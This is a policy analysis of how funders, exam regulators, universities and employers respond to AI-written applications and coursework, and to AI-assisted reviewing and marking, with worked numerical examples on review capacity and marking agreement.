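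In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and four other British organisations tell reviewers not to enter applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders themselves may process applications with secure AI tools, but they don't use them to make funding decisions.

### How fast applications are growing

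In April 2026 Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon published figures from 12 funders in Europe, Canada, China and Australia. Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose by 142%. The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

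Rees and Wilsdon write that nobody can yet pinpoint how much AI contributed to these changes, although several studies suggest a strong link. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the quality comparison starts four years before ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI. Higher marks could also mean better projects or just better descriptions of them.

NIH makes awards in three rounds a year. In September 2026 it had more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, even before the deadlines for small business grants, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round.

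NIH's new rules for applicants didn't prevent either record. The cap was unlikely to, because NIH found that only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six applications in 2024. Even if each of them had submitted twelve, a cap of six would have removed at most 7% of all applications. Most applications come from people who submit a few, rather than from outliers like the investigator with 40.

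AI is only one possible reason for the growth in applications to NIH. Another is that grants became harder to win. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by an NIH reviewer, puts the success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%. The blogger blames the drop largely on NIH paying for more projects in full upfront instead of year by year, which leaves less money for other new projects.

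The Association of American Medical Colleges' report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) supports this explanation. The share of new and renewed research project grants that NIH funded in full upfront rose from about 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, while the total number of competitive awards fell by 19%. The number of researchers who won an R01, NIH's standard research grant, fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

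When good applications fail, researchers submit them again. DrugMonkey describes a "barrage of returned visits" from applications that scored well in 2025 but were not funded. In a simple model, researchers write 1,000 new applications each round and resubmit 80% of those that fail. At a success rate of 20%, the total settles at about 2,780 applications a round. At 13%, it settles at about 3,290, an increase of 18% with no rise in new applications and no use of AI. If researchers resubmit only half of their failed applications, the increase is 6%.

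Low success rates probably don't explain everything, though. The AAMC found that competitive awards in fiscal year 2026 recovered to within 2% of their 2024 level. If success rates stayed low that year, as DrugMonkey expected, the main reason must have been that more people applied or that people applied more often.

The lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 made the pressure worse without adding new applications. Between October 1 and November 14, NIH cancelled over 370 review meetings, for which it had recruited 11,000 reviewers to judge 24,000 applications, according to Reed (2025), in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*. NIH then had to review the delayed applications at the same time as the next round.

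### How NIH and NSF cut back their reviews

In NIH's usual process, as described in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score. Their panel then meets to discuss roughly the top half, and every member scores each application discussed.

In November 2025 NIH reduced the share of applications that review panels discuss to between 30% and 35%. Panels now vote the rest into a middle third, labelled "competitive but not discussed", which staff may still fund, and a bottom third, which they may not. NIH also shortened the summaries that applicants receive, replacing the paragraphs describing the discussion with a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points. Applicants still get the three written critiques.

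Reed presented these changes as two-round emergency measures to clear the backlog. NIH has since extended them to four rounds and now justifies them by citing the "unprecedented number" of applications. Under the old rule, panels would have discussed about 17,500 of 35,000 applications. They now discuss about 11,400, the same number as if NIH had kept the old rule and received only 23,000.

Reviewers still read every NIH application, so the main loss is their chance to correct one another. In a meeting, one panel member can point out that another has misread the methods, or ask why two critiques disagree. If a mistaken critique pushes an application into the middle third, the panel no longer discusses it. Reed writes that the changes will not "substantially degrade" review, but offers no data to support this.

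The changes also give NIH staff more influence, since they can choose among two thirds of the applications. DrugMonkey, a blogger who served on a panel, thinks NIH funded some projects with unimpressive scores while rejecting others that reviewers loved. This impression comes from one panel, and the blogger never saw the final scores. NIH partly intended to give staff more discretion, because it wants its institutes to weigh their own priorities and rely less on numerical scores.

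In December 2025, NSF also reduced its minimum for most proposals from three external reviewers to two reviewers, and sometimes only one of them must come from outside the agency (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). According to the staff memo quoted in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*, the reasons were the 43-day government shutdown and a much smaller workforce. So funders can run short of expert time for judging proposals even without a surge in AI-written ones.

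### Do applications written with AI win more money?

The best evidence comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, published in *PNAS* in August. Researchers rarely see rejected proposals because funders keep them confidential. Qian and colleagues obtained every proposal that two large US universities submitted for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They also collected the public summaries of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards.

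They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract. First they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. This gave them human and AI versions of the same content, from which they calculated how often each word appears in the sentences of each kind. They then treated every later abstract as a mixture:

word frequencies in the abstract = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × AI frequencies

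α is the share of sentences that an LLM appears to have written or modified. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a large batch of abstracts, the best estimate of α from that word alone is 25%, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The method finds the α that best fits the frequencies of many words.

AI use rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts fell into two groups, one with an α near zero and another with an α of around 10% to 15%. Qian and colleagues compared proposals at the 25th and 75th percentiles of α. At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, which would be a relative increase of a fifth if the usual chance was near 20%. They found no statistically significant difference at NSF.

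Proposals with heavier AI use also tended to be less distinctive at both agencies. The researchers used a model to convert each abstract into numbers representing its content, then measured each abstract's distance from those the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with more AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness at NSF and 4 points lower at NIH.

Qian and colleagues don't prove that AI's fluent prose fooled NIH's reviewers into funding unoriginal work. They compared each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist, so the result isn't due to better scientists using more AI. But scientists may use AI more on conventional projects that already have good preliminary results, and NIH might have funded those anyway.

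AI may also have helped reviewers recognise good projects, since a clearly written abstract makes a project's merits easier to see, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English. NIH awards with more AI use led to about 5% more publications, though not to significantly more highly cited ones. One would expect fewer publications if AI had mainly disguised bad projects. This is weak evidence that the projects were good, since the follow-up was short and scientists who write proposals with AI may also write papers faster with it.

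The study had far fewer proposals from the NSF than from the NIH, so it could more easily have missed an effect at the NSF, and its result there doesn't show that NSF reviewers were harder to impress. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain it. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may favour safe projects that yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals look like such projects, but admits that the team can only speculate.

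The finding on distinctiveness is more worrying because it appears in all four datasets. Part of it could still come from the wording. An LLM that rewrites an unusual proposal in standard phrases might lower its distinctiveness score without changing the idea. The 2021 abstracts could test this, since each original and its GPT-3.5 version should contain the same idea. If the GPT-3.5 versions score as less distinctive than the originals, the measure partly reflects style.

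If AI does help, each applicant has a reason to use it, but applicants as a group gain little because NIH's budget doesn't grow when proposals improve. Once everyone uses AI, the advantage disappears, and the agency receives more proposals that resemble one another.

### What happens when applications outgrow reviewing time

An invented example shows how extra applications can worsen decisions even if every reviewer works as hard as before. A funder receives 1,000 applications, 200 strong and 800 weak. Its reviewers have 4,000 hours, or 4 hours per application. They pass 80% of the strong applications (160) and 20% of the weak ones (160), so half of those that pass are strong. The funder has money for all 320.

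Now suppose that AI makes applications easier to write and their number rises from 1,000 to 1,570, matching the 57% average growth that Rees and Wilsdon found. Suppose also that all the extra applications are weak. With 4,000 hours in total, the reviewers now have about 2.5 hours for each application.

If reviewers stay as accurate as before, they still pass 160 strong applications, but they also pass 274 of the 1,370 weak ones (20%). The share of passed applications that are strong falls to 37% (160 of 434). If the shorter reading time makes reviewers less accurate, so that they pass 70% of the strong applications and 30% of the weak, they pass 140 strong and 411 weak, and the strong share falls to 25%.

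The money hasn't grown, so the last column of the table assumes that the funder picks 320 projects at random from those that pass.

| | Hours for each | Strong passed | Weak passed | Strong share | Strong projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 4 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 160 |
| After, same accuracy | 2.5 | 160 | 274 | 37% | 118 |
| After, lower accuracy | 2.5 | 140 | 411 | 25% | 81 |

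The number of strong projects funded falls by half. Slightly more than half of that loss would occur even if reviewers stayed as accurate as before, because there are more weak applications for them to pass by mistake, and the rest occurs because reviewers rush.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the extra applications are weak. If 20% of them were strong, as before, and accuracy stayed the same, half of the applications that passed would still be strong and the funder would still fund 160 strong projects, but it would turn away many more strong applicants. Rees and Wilsdon expect something like this, with reviewers making "largely arbitrary choices" among many good applications.

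Their quality figures seem to support this milder version, since fewer applications now fall below the threshold. But this would also happen if AI made weak projects look better on paper, and reviewers would then become less accurate even with 4 hours for each application. To find out which is happening, funders would need to know how good the projects are, independently of how well the applications describe them.

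### Rationing the right to be reviewed

A funder or conference can respond by reviewing fewer submissions. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for language-processing research, adopted an unusually complete version of this approach for submissions from October 2026. It had received about 17,000 submissions in May, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). The organisers also mention "outright spam" but don't estimate how much of the growth in submissions is due to AI.

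The policy limits the number of papers reviewed to what the available reviewers can handle by requiring each submission to name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. That person doesn't have to be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. One person can support at most two papers and may have to write up to ten reviews in return. If each paper needs three reviews, two supported papers use six of those ten, which can leave up to four for other papers.

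Papers without a named reviewer enter a lottery for the spare reviewing capacity, and the organisers reject the losers unread. Each author may submit up to 20 papers per round, with no more than five as first author. If a named reviewer drops out without finding a replacement, the organisers reject every paper that person supported or co-wrote.

This is cleverer than a simple cap because reviewing capacity grows with submissions. Vouching should also discourage spam, since organisers can penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse bad papers. NIH's cap of six applications adds no reviewers and does little about many people each submitting one or two.

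Choosing applications by lottery and reviewing them carefully can be better than reading everything badly. In the example above, suppose the funder draws 1,000 of the 1,570 applications at random and reviews each for the full 4 hours. About 127 of the 200 strong applications are drawn and 102 of them pass, along with 175 weak ones. The funder can afford all of these, so it funds 102 strong projects, compared with 81 if hurried reviewers read everything. But if reviewers could read each application in 2.5 hours without losing accuracy, it would fund 118 strong projects without a lottery, and the lottery would be a mistake. A lottery is therefore worth considering only when hurrying makes reviews much less accurate.

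It is also unfair to the 73 strong applicants who lose the draw, because nobody reads their work. At ACL Rolling Review the risk falls mainly on newcomers, who often can't review and may not know anyone who can review for them. A first-time author at a small university may need luck to find a reviewer, while an equally good one in a famous laboratory can ask a colleague.

The organisers know this and have broadened the criteria for reviewers. They also plan a mentoring scheme and a way for people with equivalent experience to qualify as reviewers. But they refused to let newcomers submit one paper without supplying a reviewer. Most authors who supplied no reviewer had submitted only one paper, so the exemption would have readmitted most of the papers that caused the overload.

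Some funders also require applicants to review one another's proposals, a system called distributed peer review. UKRI's plans to modernise grant assessment include using it more widely from October 2026 for schemes that attract many applications. One of its councils, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), is trying it for the outline stage of large grants, and AHRC (2026) argues that it brings in a wider range of perspectives than a panel. Under one set of British rules, the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants have their own proposals rejected if they submit their reviews late or give consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores.

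In the invented example, distributed review would bring 570 extra reviewers with the 570 extra applications, so nobody would have to read faster. But people who write weak applications may also be weak judges, and all the reviewers are competing for the same money. Compulsory reviewing also tempts people to give the job to an LLM. At ICML, most of the reviewers caught breaking the ban were authors who had to review because they had submitted papers.

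### Helping reviewers to read more

The alternative is to let reviewers use AI, or to have the funder use it for them. In the example, a tool that cut the time needed for a proper assessment from 4 hours to 2.5 would prevent the harm from rushed reviews and raise the number of strong projects funded from 81 to 118, without rejecting any strong applicant by lottery.

But saving time wouldn't fully undo the effect of the extra applications. For half of the applications they pass to be strong again, reviewers would have to pass only about 12% of weak ones, instead of 20%, while still passing 80% of strong ones. As well as speeding reviewers up, AI would have to make them more accurate than they were before the extra applications. It may be able to do this by finding errors, but the ICML trial didn't test that, and most funders' rules forbid reviewers to try it. AI help with reading also wouldn't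 give NIH's panels more time for discussion.

As a first step, UKRI will have AI assess past applications and will compare the results with the decisions people made. This is safe because no applicant's funding depends on it, but it measures the AI's agreement with people more than the quality of its assessments. If the AI disagrees with a panel, either could be right, and UKRI can't see what a rejected project would have achieved. It could learn more by also checking how well the AI and the panels each predicted the success of the projects it funded.

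Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written applications "impossible to enforce" and suggest that funders should judge researchers and their past work more than the proposal. AI would draw up a shortlist by comparing applicants' publications, collaborations and careers. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but this approach would hurt early-career researchers, who have the shortest records, and people changing fields.

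AI assistance also has drawbacks for applicants. Those with unpublished ideas have to trust the funder's security. The model could also undervalue unusual projects, since GPT-4o judged originality poorly in finance papers. As with CHI's desk-rejection tool, the risk is greatest in triage, when funders quickly sort applications to decide which get a full review. UKRI will test triage by its own staff, who could also reject promising projects but can at least be held responsible for it.

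## Marking exams and coursework

The rules for school exams in England restrict AI use by both students and exam boards, whereas most research funders restrict reviewers more than applicants. Students may not pass off AI output as their own work, and exam boards may not let AI alone decide a mark. Ofqual, the regulator behind these rules, oversees GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. According to Ofqual (2024), some 240 exam boards and other awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year.

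Journals mainly judge the paper, so they can let authors write with AI. A grade, however, certifies what the student can do, and a university relies on that when it admits someone for an A in history. The penalties reflect this. A student who uses AI for coursework without disclosing it can lose the entire A level or GCSE, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

### Why the marker must be a person

The rule on markers is based on a legal definition. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that under Ofqual's rules, only "a person" can be an assessor, the role that covers both marking and checking marks. Software therefore can't be the assessor. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

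In September 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker would break its rules. One of its reasons was a definition, which it could rewrite, so the others matter more: the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how marks are awarded. Ofqual doesn't object to all automation. Its policy doesn't count a computer as AI if it applies a marking scheme fixed in advance by human experts, because it can't adapt beyond that scheme.

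Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* that students must also be able to challenge their marks. An LLM's marks are harder to dispute, Bauckham writes, because even experts can't easily explain them. In Bauckham's view, even a technically perfect system would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes.

An exam board could avoid having to explain an AI's marks by giving any student who objects a fresh mark from a human examiner, but this protects only the students who ask. A student who can't find out why an answer scored 11 out of 20 has little basis for deciding whether to ask.

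The argument from trust is weaker. If AI did mark better than people, excluding it to preserve confidence would harm the students whose work human examiners mark wrongly. Trust is a good reason to introduce AI marking slowly and openly, but a weak one for excluding it permanently. Bauckham says only that AI is nowhere near ready for now, not that it should never be used.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. The update has a more welcoming tone, and in it Ofqual promises to enable "safe AI-driven innovation", but the regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Companies that sell marking technology would like to move faster. RM, which is adding AI marking to its platform, notes in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to adopt AI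 marking sooner than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

### AI as a second marker

Ofqual's fullest treatment of the subject is a January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026). It distinguishes four kinds of marking system, which carry different risks.

| Marking system | Can experts fully explain each mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Possible sources of bias |
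|---|---|---|---|
| Older software that scores features chosen by its designers | Yes | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
| Neural network trained on human-marked answers | No | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
| LLM given extra training on human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Those marks, and the LLM's original training data |
| General-purpose LLM given instructions | No | Not necessarily | The LLM's original training data |

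General-purpose LLMs are attractive because an exam board could use one model to mark many subjects instead of building a system for each. They are also the hardest marking systems to vouch for, because the board can neither control nor fully describe their training data.

Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support AI marking in general, and that each qualification needs its own evidence. A system that marks two-sentence science answers well may do badly on history essays, where good answers can take forms that nobody predicted. Gathering this evidence is expensive, so AI marking suits exams that repeatedly set similar tasks to similar people, such as Duolingo's English test.

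Ofqual is much keener on using AI to check human marking. An AI that is too unreliable to mark alone can still be a useful check. Suppose that human examiners give a seriously wrong mark to 5% of answers and an AI does so to 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI replaced the examiners, the number of errors would double. If instead both marked every answer separately, and a senior examiner correctly re-marked the answers on which they differed, the senior examiner would have to look at about 14% of the answers, and at most 0.5% would keep a wrong mark. The real benefit would be smaller, because an unusual answer can mislead both the examiner and the AI.

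This arrangement improves marking but saves no money, and the most common motive for AI marking is to save time and money, which requires people to mark less. The AI could mark first and a person could check its work, but Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) points out that there is "no efficiency gain", in the working paper's words, if the checker properly reviews every answer, and that a checker who does less is hardly making the judgement.

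People who check a mark are influenced by it, much as a reviewer can be by an official AI review. Wonkhe describes a randomised experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received a piece of student work wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI. Teachers who thought an AI had given the mark ended up 22% further from the correct one when 5 was too low than those who thought a colleague had. When 5 was too high, both groups corrected it equally well.

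Wonkhe reasonably concludes that deference to AI hurts students, but the effect could be small in absolute terms. If teachers left a student one mark short after seeing a colleague's mark, they would have left the student 1.22 marks short after seeing an AI's. The experiment also compares only the two labels, so it shows how much more teachers defer to an AI than to a colleague. The effect of seeing any mark at all could be much larger.

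Marking separately avoids the problem, but not every awarding organisation requires it. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* lets assessors use AI if they review every submission in full and check the AI's output for accuracy, bias and fit with the marking criteria. That rule complies with Ofqual's policy, but NCFE would find it hard to tell an assessor who read the essay from one who skimmed it and agreed with the AI.

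### How closely AI and human marks agree

Supporters of AI marking frequently cite how often it agrees with human markers. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that achieved more than 91% agreement with carefully checked human marks across tens of thousands of answers. The project sent answers to a person when the AI had low confidence in its mark. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, doesn't name the project or say whether the 91% includes those answers.

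A figure like 91% can also mean very different things, because two markers will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a question is worth one mark, and that both the examiner and the AI award it to 900 of 1,000 students. If they chose those students at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5:

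(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

If the question were harder and each awarded the mark to 500 students, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82. On the easy question, a program that gave everybody the mark without reading anything would agree with the examiner 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. For essays, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

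AI marking should be compared with human marking, and human markers also disagree. The e-Assessment Association mentions that they get tired and that their standards drift. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that students receive the grade a senior examiner's marking would have given them about 96% of the time in maths, but only 52% of the time in combined English language and literature. An AI that often disagrees with one examiner's essay marks may therefore be no worse than a second examiner.

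In a 2025 study in the *British Educational Research Journal*, Flodén had ChatGPT mark 463 responses to three master's-level exams. It gave the same grade as the teacher 30% of the time and a neighbouring grade 45% of the time. It also tended to avoid very high and very low marks on individual questions, which hurts the best students most. The study used GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, so current models would probably agree with teachers far more often. It is still worth testing whether they avoid extreme marks, because a model can do so and agree well with teachers on average.

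A high overall agreement rate can also hide unfairness to a particular group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students write in an unusual style, and the AI agrees with examiners on only 73% of their answers but 93% of everyone else's. Overall agreement is still 91%. This is one reason Williamson doesn't accept agreement with human marks as sufficient evidence.

There is some evidence that AI marking treats racial and ethnic groups differently. Bauckham cites a study by Johnson and Zhang, researchers at the testing company ETS, in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently". In their 2024 study, GPT-4o scored about 13,000 essays by American school students on a six-point scale. Its marks were about 0.9 points lower than those of human markers, but about 1.1 points lower when the writer was Asian American. An exam board could correct the overall gap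 by adding 0.9 to every mark, but Asian American students would still lose 0.2 points. The result is for one older model without special training, and human markers can be biased as well. But a biased model could affect every script in an exam, rather than the few hundred that one examiner marks.

### Coursework that nobody supervises

Ofqual has grown steadily more worried about students' use of AI. In 2024 it reported only modest numbers of coursework cheating cases. In July 2026, according to *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026), Bauckham planned to promise "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications. Ofqual's strongest statement is its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* of 18 November 2026, in which Bauckham writes that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether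 unsupervised work, especially extended writing, is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications, and will consider other subjects.

Coursework makes up 20% of the marks in these A levels. If AI raised a student's coursework mark from 50% to 90%, the overall mark would rise by 8 percentage points, which can be enough to change the grade. Honest students lose out even if their own marks stay the same, because they compete for university places with students whose marks rose.

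Ofqual's April 2026 advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, tells exam boards to treat the output of detection software as evidence but never as the sole basis for a decision. The note also warns that moderators who spend time looking for AI use may have less time for their ordinary work of checking that schools mark to the same standard. AI use by students can therefore reduce evaluators' capacity even when students submit no more work than before.

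According to Ofqual's advice note, the tasks most at risk are those that require essays, digital images, audio or code, which AI can easily produce, unlike a live performance or a physical object. Long projects done at home also give students more opportunity to use AI than short supervised tasks. Ofqual suggests that tasks tied to a particular context or data set may be harder for AI, but this protection is probably weak now, since a student can give the data set to the model.

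Universities face the same problem, and more of their assessment is at risk. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI for assessed work. Much of that use is legitimate, such as asking for an explanation, so 94% is not a cheating rate. Fleming and Harrison-Graves also describe research by the Office for Students, which regulates England's universities, and the charity Advance HE. Some of the students interviewed felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade, and were frustrated that their universities couldn't tell AI work from human work. A rule that universities can't enforce may therefore push students to break it even when they would rather obey it.

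### Supervised exams and tasks that include AI

One response is to supervise students. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that the Office for Students assumes secure assessment will usually be the most effective way to confirm what students know. In McVitty's summary, the accompanying research found that relying on AI detection is "a dead-end strategy". Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that secure assessment will in many cases mean testing students without AI. UCL's law school has already moved towards in-person assessment.

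Students can still cheat under supervision. In its November letter, Ofqual also tells exam boards to prepare for smart glasses and other AI-enabled wearables, and to make sure that invigilators are trained to spot them by summer 2027. Even so, looking for a forbidden device is much easier than working out who wrote an essay at home.

The more serious objection is that exams can't test everything. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), the university provost quoted in the title also calls such exams a poor test of students' skills. Ofqual concedes part of this in its advice note, which says that removing internet access may stop students from showing the full range of research skills an assessment is supposed to measure. A three-hour exam can show that a student understands the causes of the English Civil War, but not that the student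 can spend a month finding sources and deciding which to believe.

The other response is to let students use AI and assess how well they use it. Ofqual allows this where AI use is part of what the qualification is meant to test. It advises exam boards to set clear limits on that use, tell students how to acknowledge it, and protect the parts of the assessment where AI would be inappropriate. Most students in the Office for Students research thought they would need AI skills after university and wanted their institutions to teach those skills.

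A task that permits AI has to distinguish students who use it well from those who copy its answer. An essay does this poorly if the model can write a first-class one by itself. One solution is to follow AI-assisted coursework with a supervised test of whether the student understood it. A history student could research and draft with AI for a month, then explain under supervision why one source is more reliable than another, or find the mistakes in an AI-written account of the same events.

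A ten-minute oral exam for each of 300 students takes 50 hours of examiners' already scarce time, not counting the time needed to read the essays. A supervised written test about the coursework would take less time and would catch many students who didn't understand what they had submitted, though it would favour those who write well under pressure. For A level history, such a test seems a better replacement for the current coursework than another ordinary exam.

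### Where only the marker may use AI

Texas has a stronger asymmetry than England. Schoolchildren take the state's STAAR tests without AI help, but in 2024 the state began using software to score their written answers. That April, the *Texas Tribune* reported that the software had been trained on about 3,000 human-scored answers, and that people would re-score about a quarter of the answers it marked, including those with low-confidence scores. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Officials stressed that the software, unlike a chatbot, wouldn't keep learning as it scored answers. A law passed in 2025 replaces STAAR with three shorter tests a year from the 2027–28 school year.

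Ofqual's policy wouldn't allow an English exam board to do this, because no person judges most of the answers. One of the Texas system's safeguards is to send low-confidence answers to people, but this doesn't catch mistakes in answers the software scores with high confidence. Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI models don't necessarily reflect their accuracy. The state would also need to re-score a random sample of the high-confidence answers to learn how often the software scores them wrongly.

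Universities in England mark their own students' work, and Ofqual's rules on markers don't cover them. According to Guttridge's *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, Imperial College London strictly regulates students' use of AI but appears to have no firm guidance on how far lecturers may use it for assessment. Departments take different approaches, and some use AI to help with marking and feedback.

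Other universities have begun to set limits. LSE's *AI assisted marking and feedback* (2025), written with King's College London and the University of Southampton, covers AI-assisted marking but not automated marking. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on use of artificial intelligence in marking and feedback* says that AI should support academics' judgement without replacing it, and that academics should tell students when and how they use it. A year-long trial of marking tools in British colleges and universities, which ended in August 2026, should provide more evidence. According to Jisc's *Artificial intelligence*, the trial's report was due in the autumn.

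McVitty reports that the Office for Students now also expects universities to oversee how staff use AI to give feedback. That makes it harder for a university to regulate students' use of AI closely while leaving lecturers to decide for themselves how to use it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

A dispute at Northeastern University in Boston shows why students object. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that a business student had found traces of ChatGPT in a lecturer's teaching materials, although the course restricted students' use of AI. The student asked for a refund of about $8,000 in tuition for the course, but the university refused.

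Letting teachers use AI when students can't isn't unfair in itself. A teacher may look at the answer sheet during a maths test and the students may not, because the test is meant to show whether the students can solve the problems. Similarly, having AI write a student's essay defeats the purpose of setting it, but having AI mark the essay may not. Purpose also matters in the Northeastern complaint, which isn't simply about equal treatment. The student was paying for teaching and could reasonably ask whether the lecturer had provided it.

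Even when the rules on AI differ for students and teachers, the teacher owes the student a competent judgement, some explanation of it and a way to challenge it. A lecturer who pastes 80 essays into a chatbot and copies out the marks has not given a competent judgement unless someone has tested how well that chatbot marks such essays. The lecturer has probably not explained the marks either, since the reasons an LLM gives for a mark may not be what produced it. Human markers can fail in the same ways, and a tired lecturer who writes "good, but needs more depth" on every essay meets none of these obligations.

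When AI gives feedback during a course, teachers may miss what they would have learned from reading their students' work. Bauckham mentions this drawback but accepts that AI could give teachers more time for planning and for supporting students. A teacher who never reads the essays won't notice that half the class has misunderstood the same idea, unless the AI reports it. This matters much less in a final exam, because the examiner will never teach the student.

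The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students at English universities, can't consider complaints about academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved a higher mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argues that this protects a mark from challenge only if an expert actually formed a view of the work. Whether a lecturer or a chatbot decided the mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.

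An OIA case summary from July 2025 describes an MBA student's complaint that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI detector's result. This was fair to the marker, and the same principle should protect students who can explain how they wrote an essay that a detector flags. But the university's defence worked because the marker said no AI was involved, and a university that openly uses AI to mark will have to show what the human did.

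If Wonkhe is right, AI marks at universities could be easier to challenge than human ones, though Bauckham fears the opposite for school exams. Universities would then have a strong practical reason to make markers record their own mark before they see the AI's. The record would show that an expert had judged the work, and students would get an independent human opinion, with the AI's mark as a check on it.

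Students also have a reasonable claim to know when AI has helped to mark their work. Wonkhe reports that surveys find them strongly opposed to AI marking, although it thinks these surveys leave out important details, such as whether a human is involved. The University of Exeter cites emerging research in which students respond well to AI-supported feedback when staff use it openly and responsibly. These findings are compatible, since a student may welcome extra comments from an AI and still want a person to decide the grade. NCFE tells schools and colleges to inform students when AI assists with marking or feedback. Otherwise, a student who suspects that a chatbot chose the mark can only judge from the wording of the feedback or use an unreliable detector.

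## Job applications and hiring

Employers, who evaluate applications, usually have more freedom to use AI than the candidates who write them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys which found that more than 80% of US employers, and virtually all of the Fortune 500, use AI tools in hiring. Yet many recruiters object when candidates use AI. Fortune (2025) cites a 2024 survey by the CV-writing company CV Genius in which about 80% of hiring managers disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters. Over half said they were significantly less likely to hire a candidate who had used AI. About 74% thought they could spot AI use, though that figure measures their confidence more than their accuracy.

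### What employers tell candidates

Anthropic sells an AI assistant, but early in 2025 it told applicants for nearly every job, "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", according to BGR's *Anthropic Is Telling Candidates Not To Use AI In Job Applications*. The request appeared below a question asking candidates to explain in 200 to 400 words why they wanted to work there. A spokesperson quoted in Xataka On's *Anthropic Adds a Warning to Its Job Applications* said the company wanted to assess people's genuine interest and motivations.

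Anthropic dropped the ban on AI in written applications that July. Under its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), candidates should write their own first draft and may then have Claude refine it. They may also use Claude to research the company and practise answers, but not to invent experience or write the application. The ban on AI in live interviews also covers take-home tests, unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic's example of an exception is a coding challenge for which candidates may use Claude.

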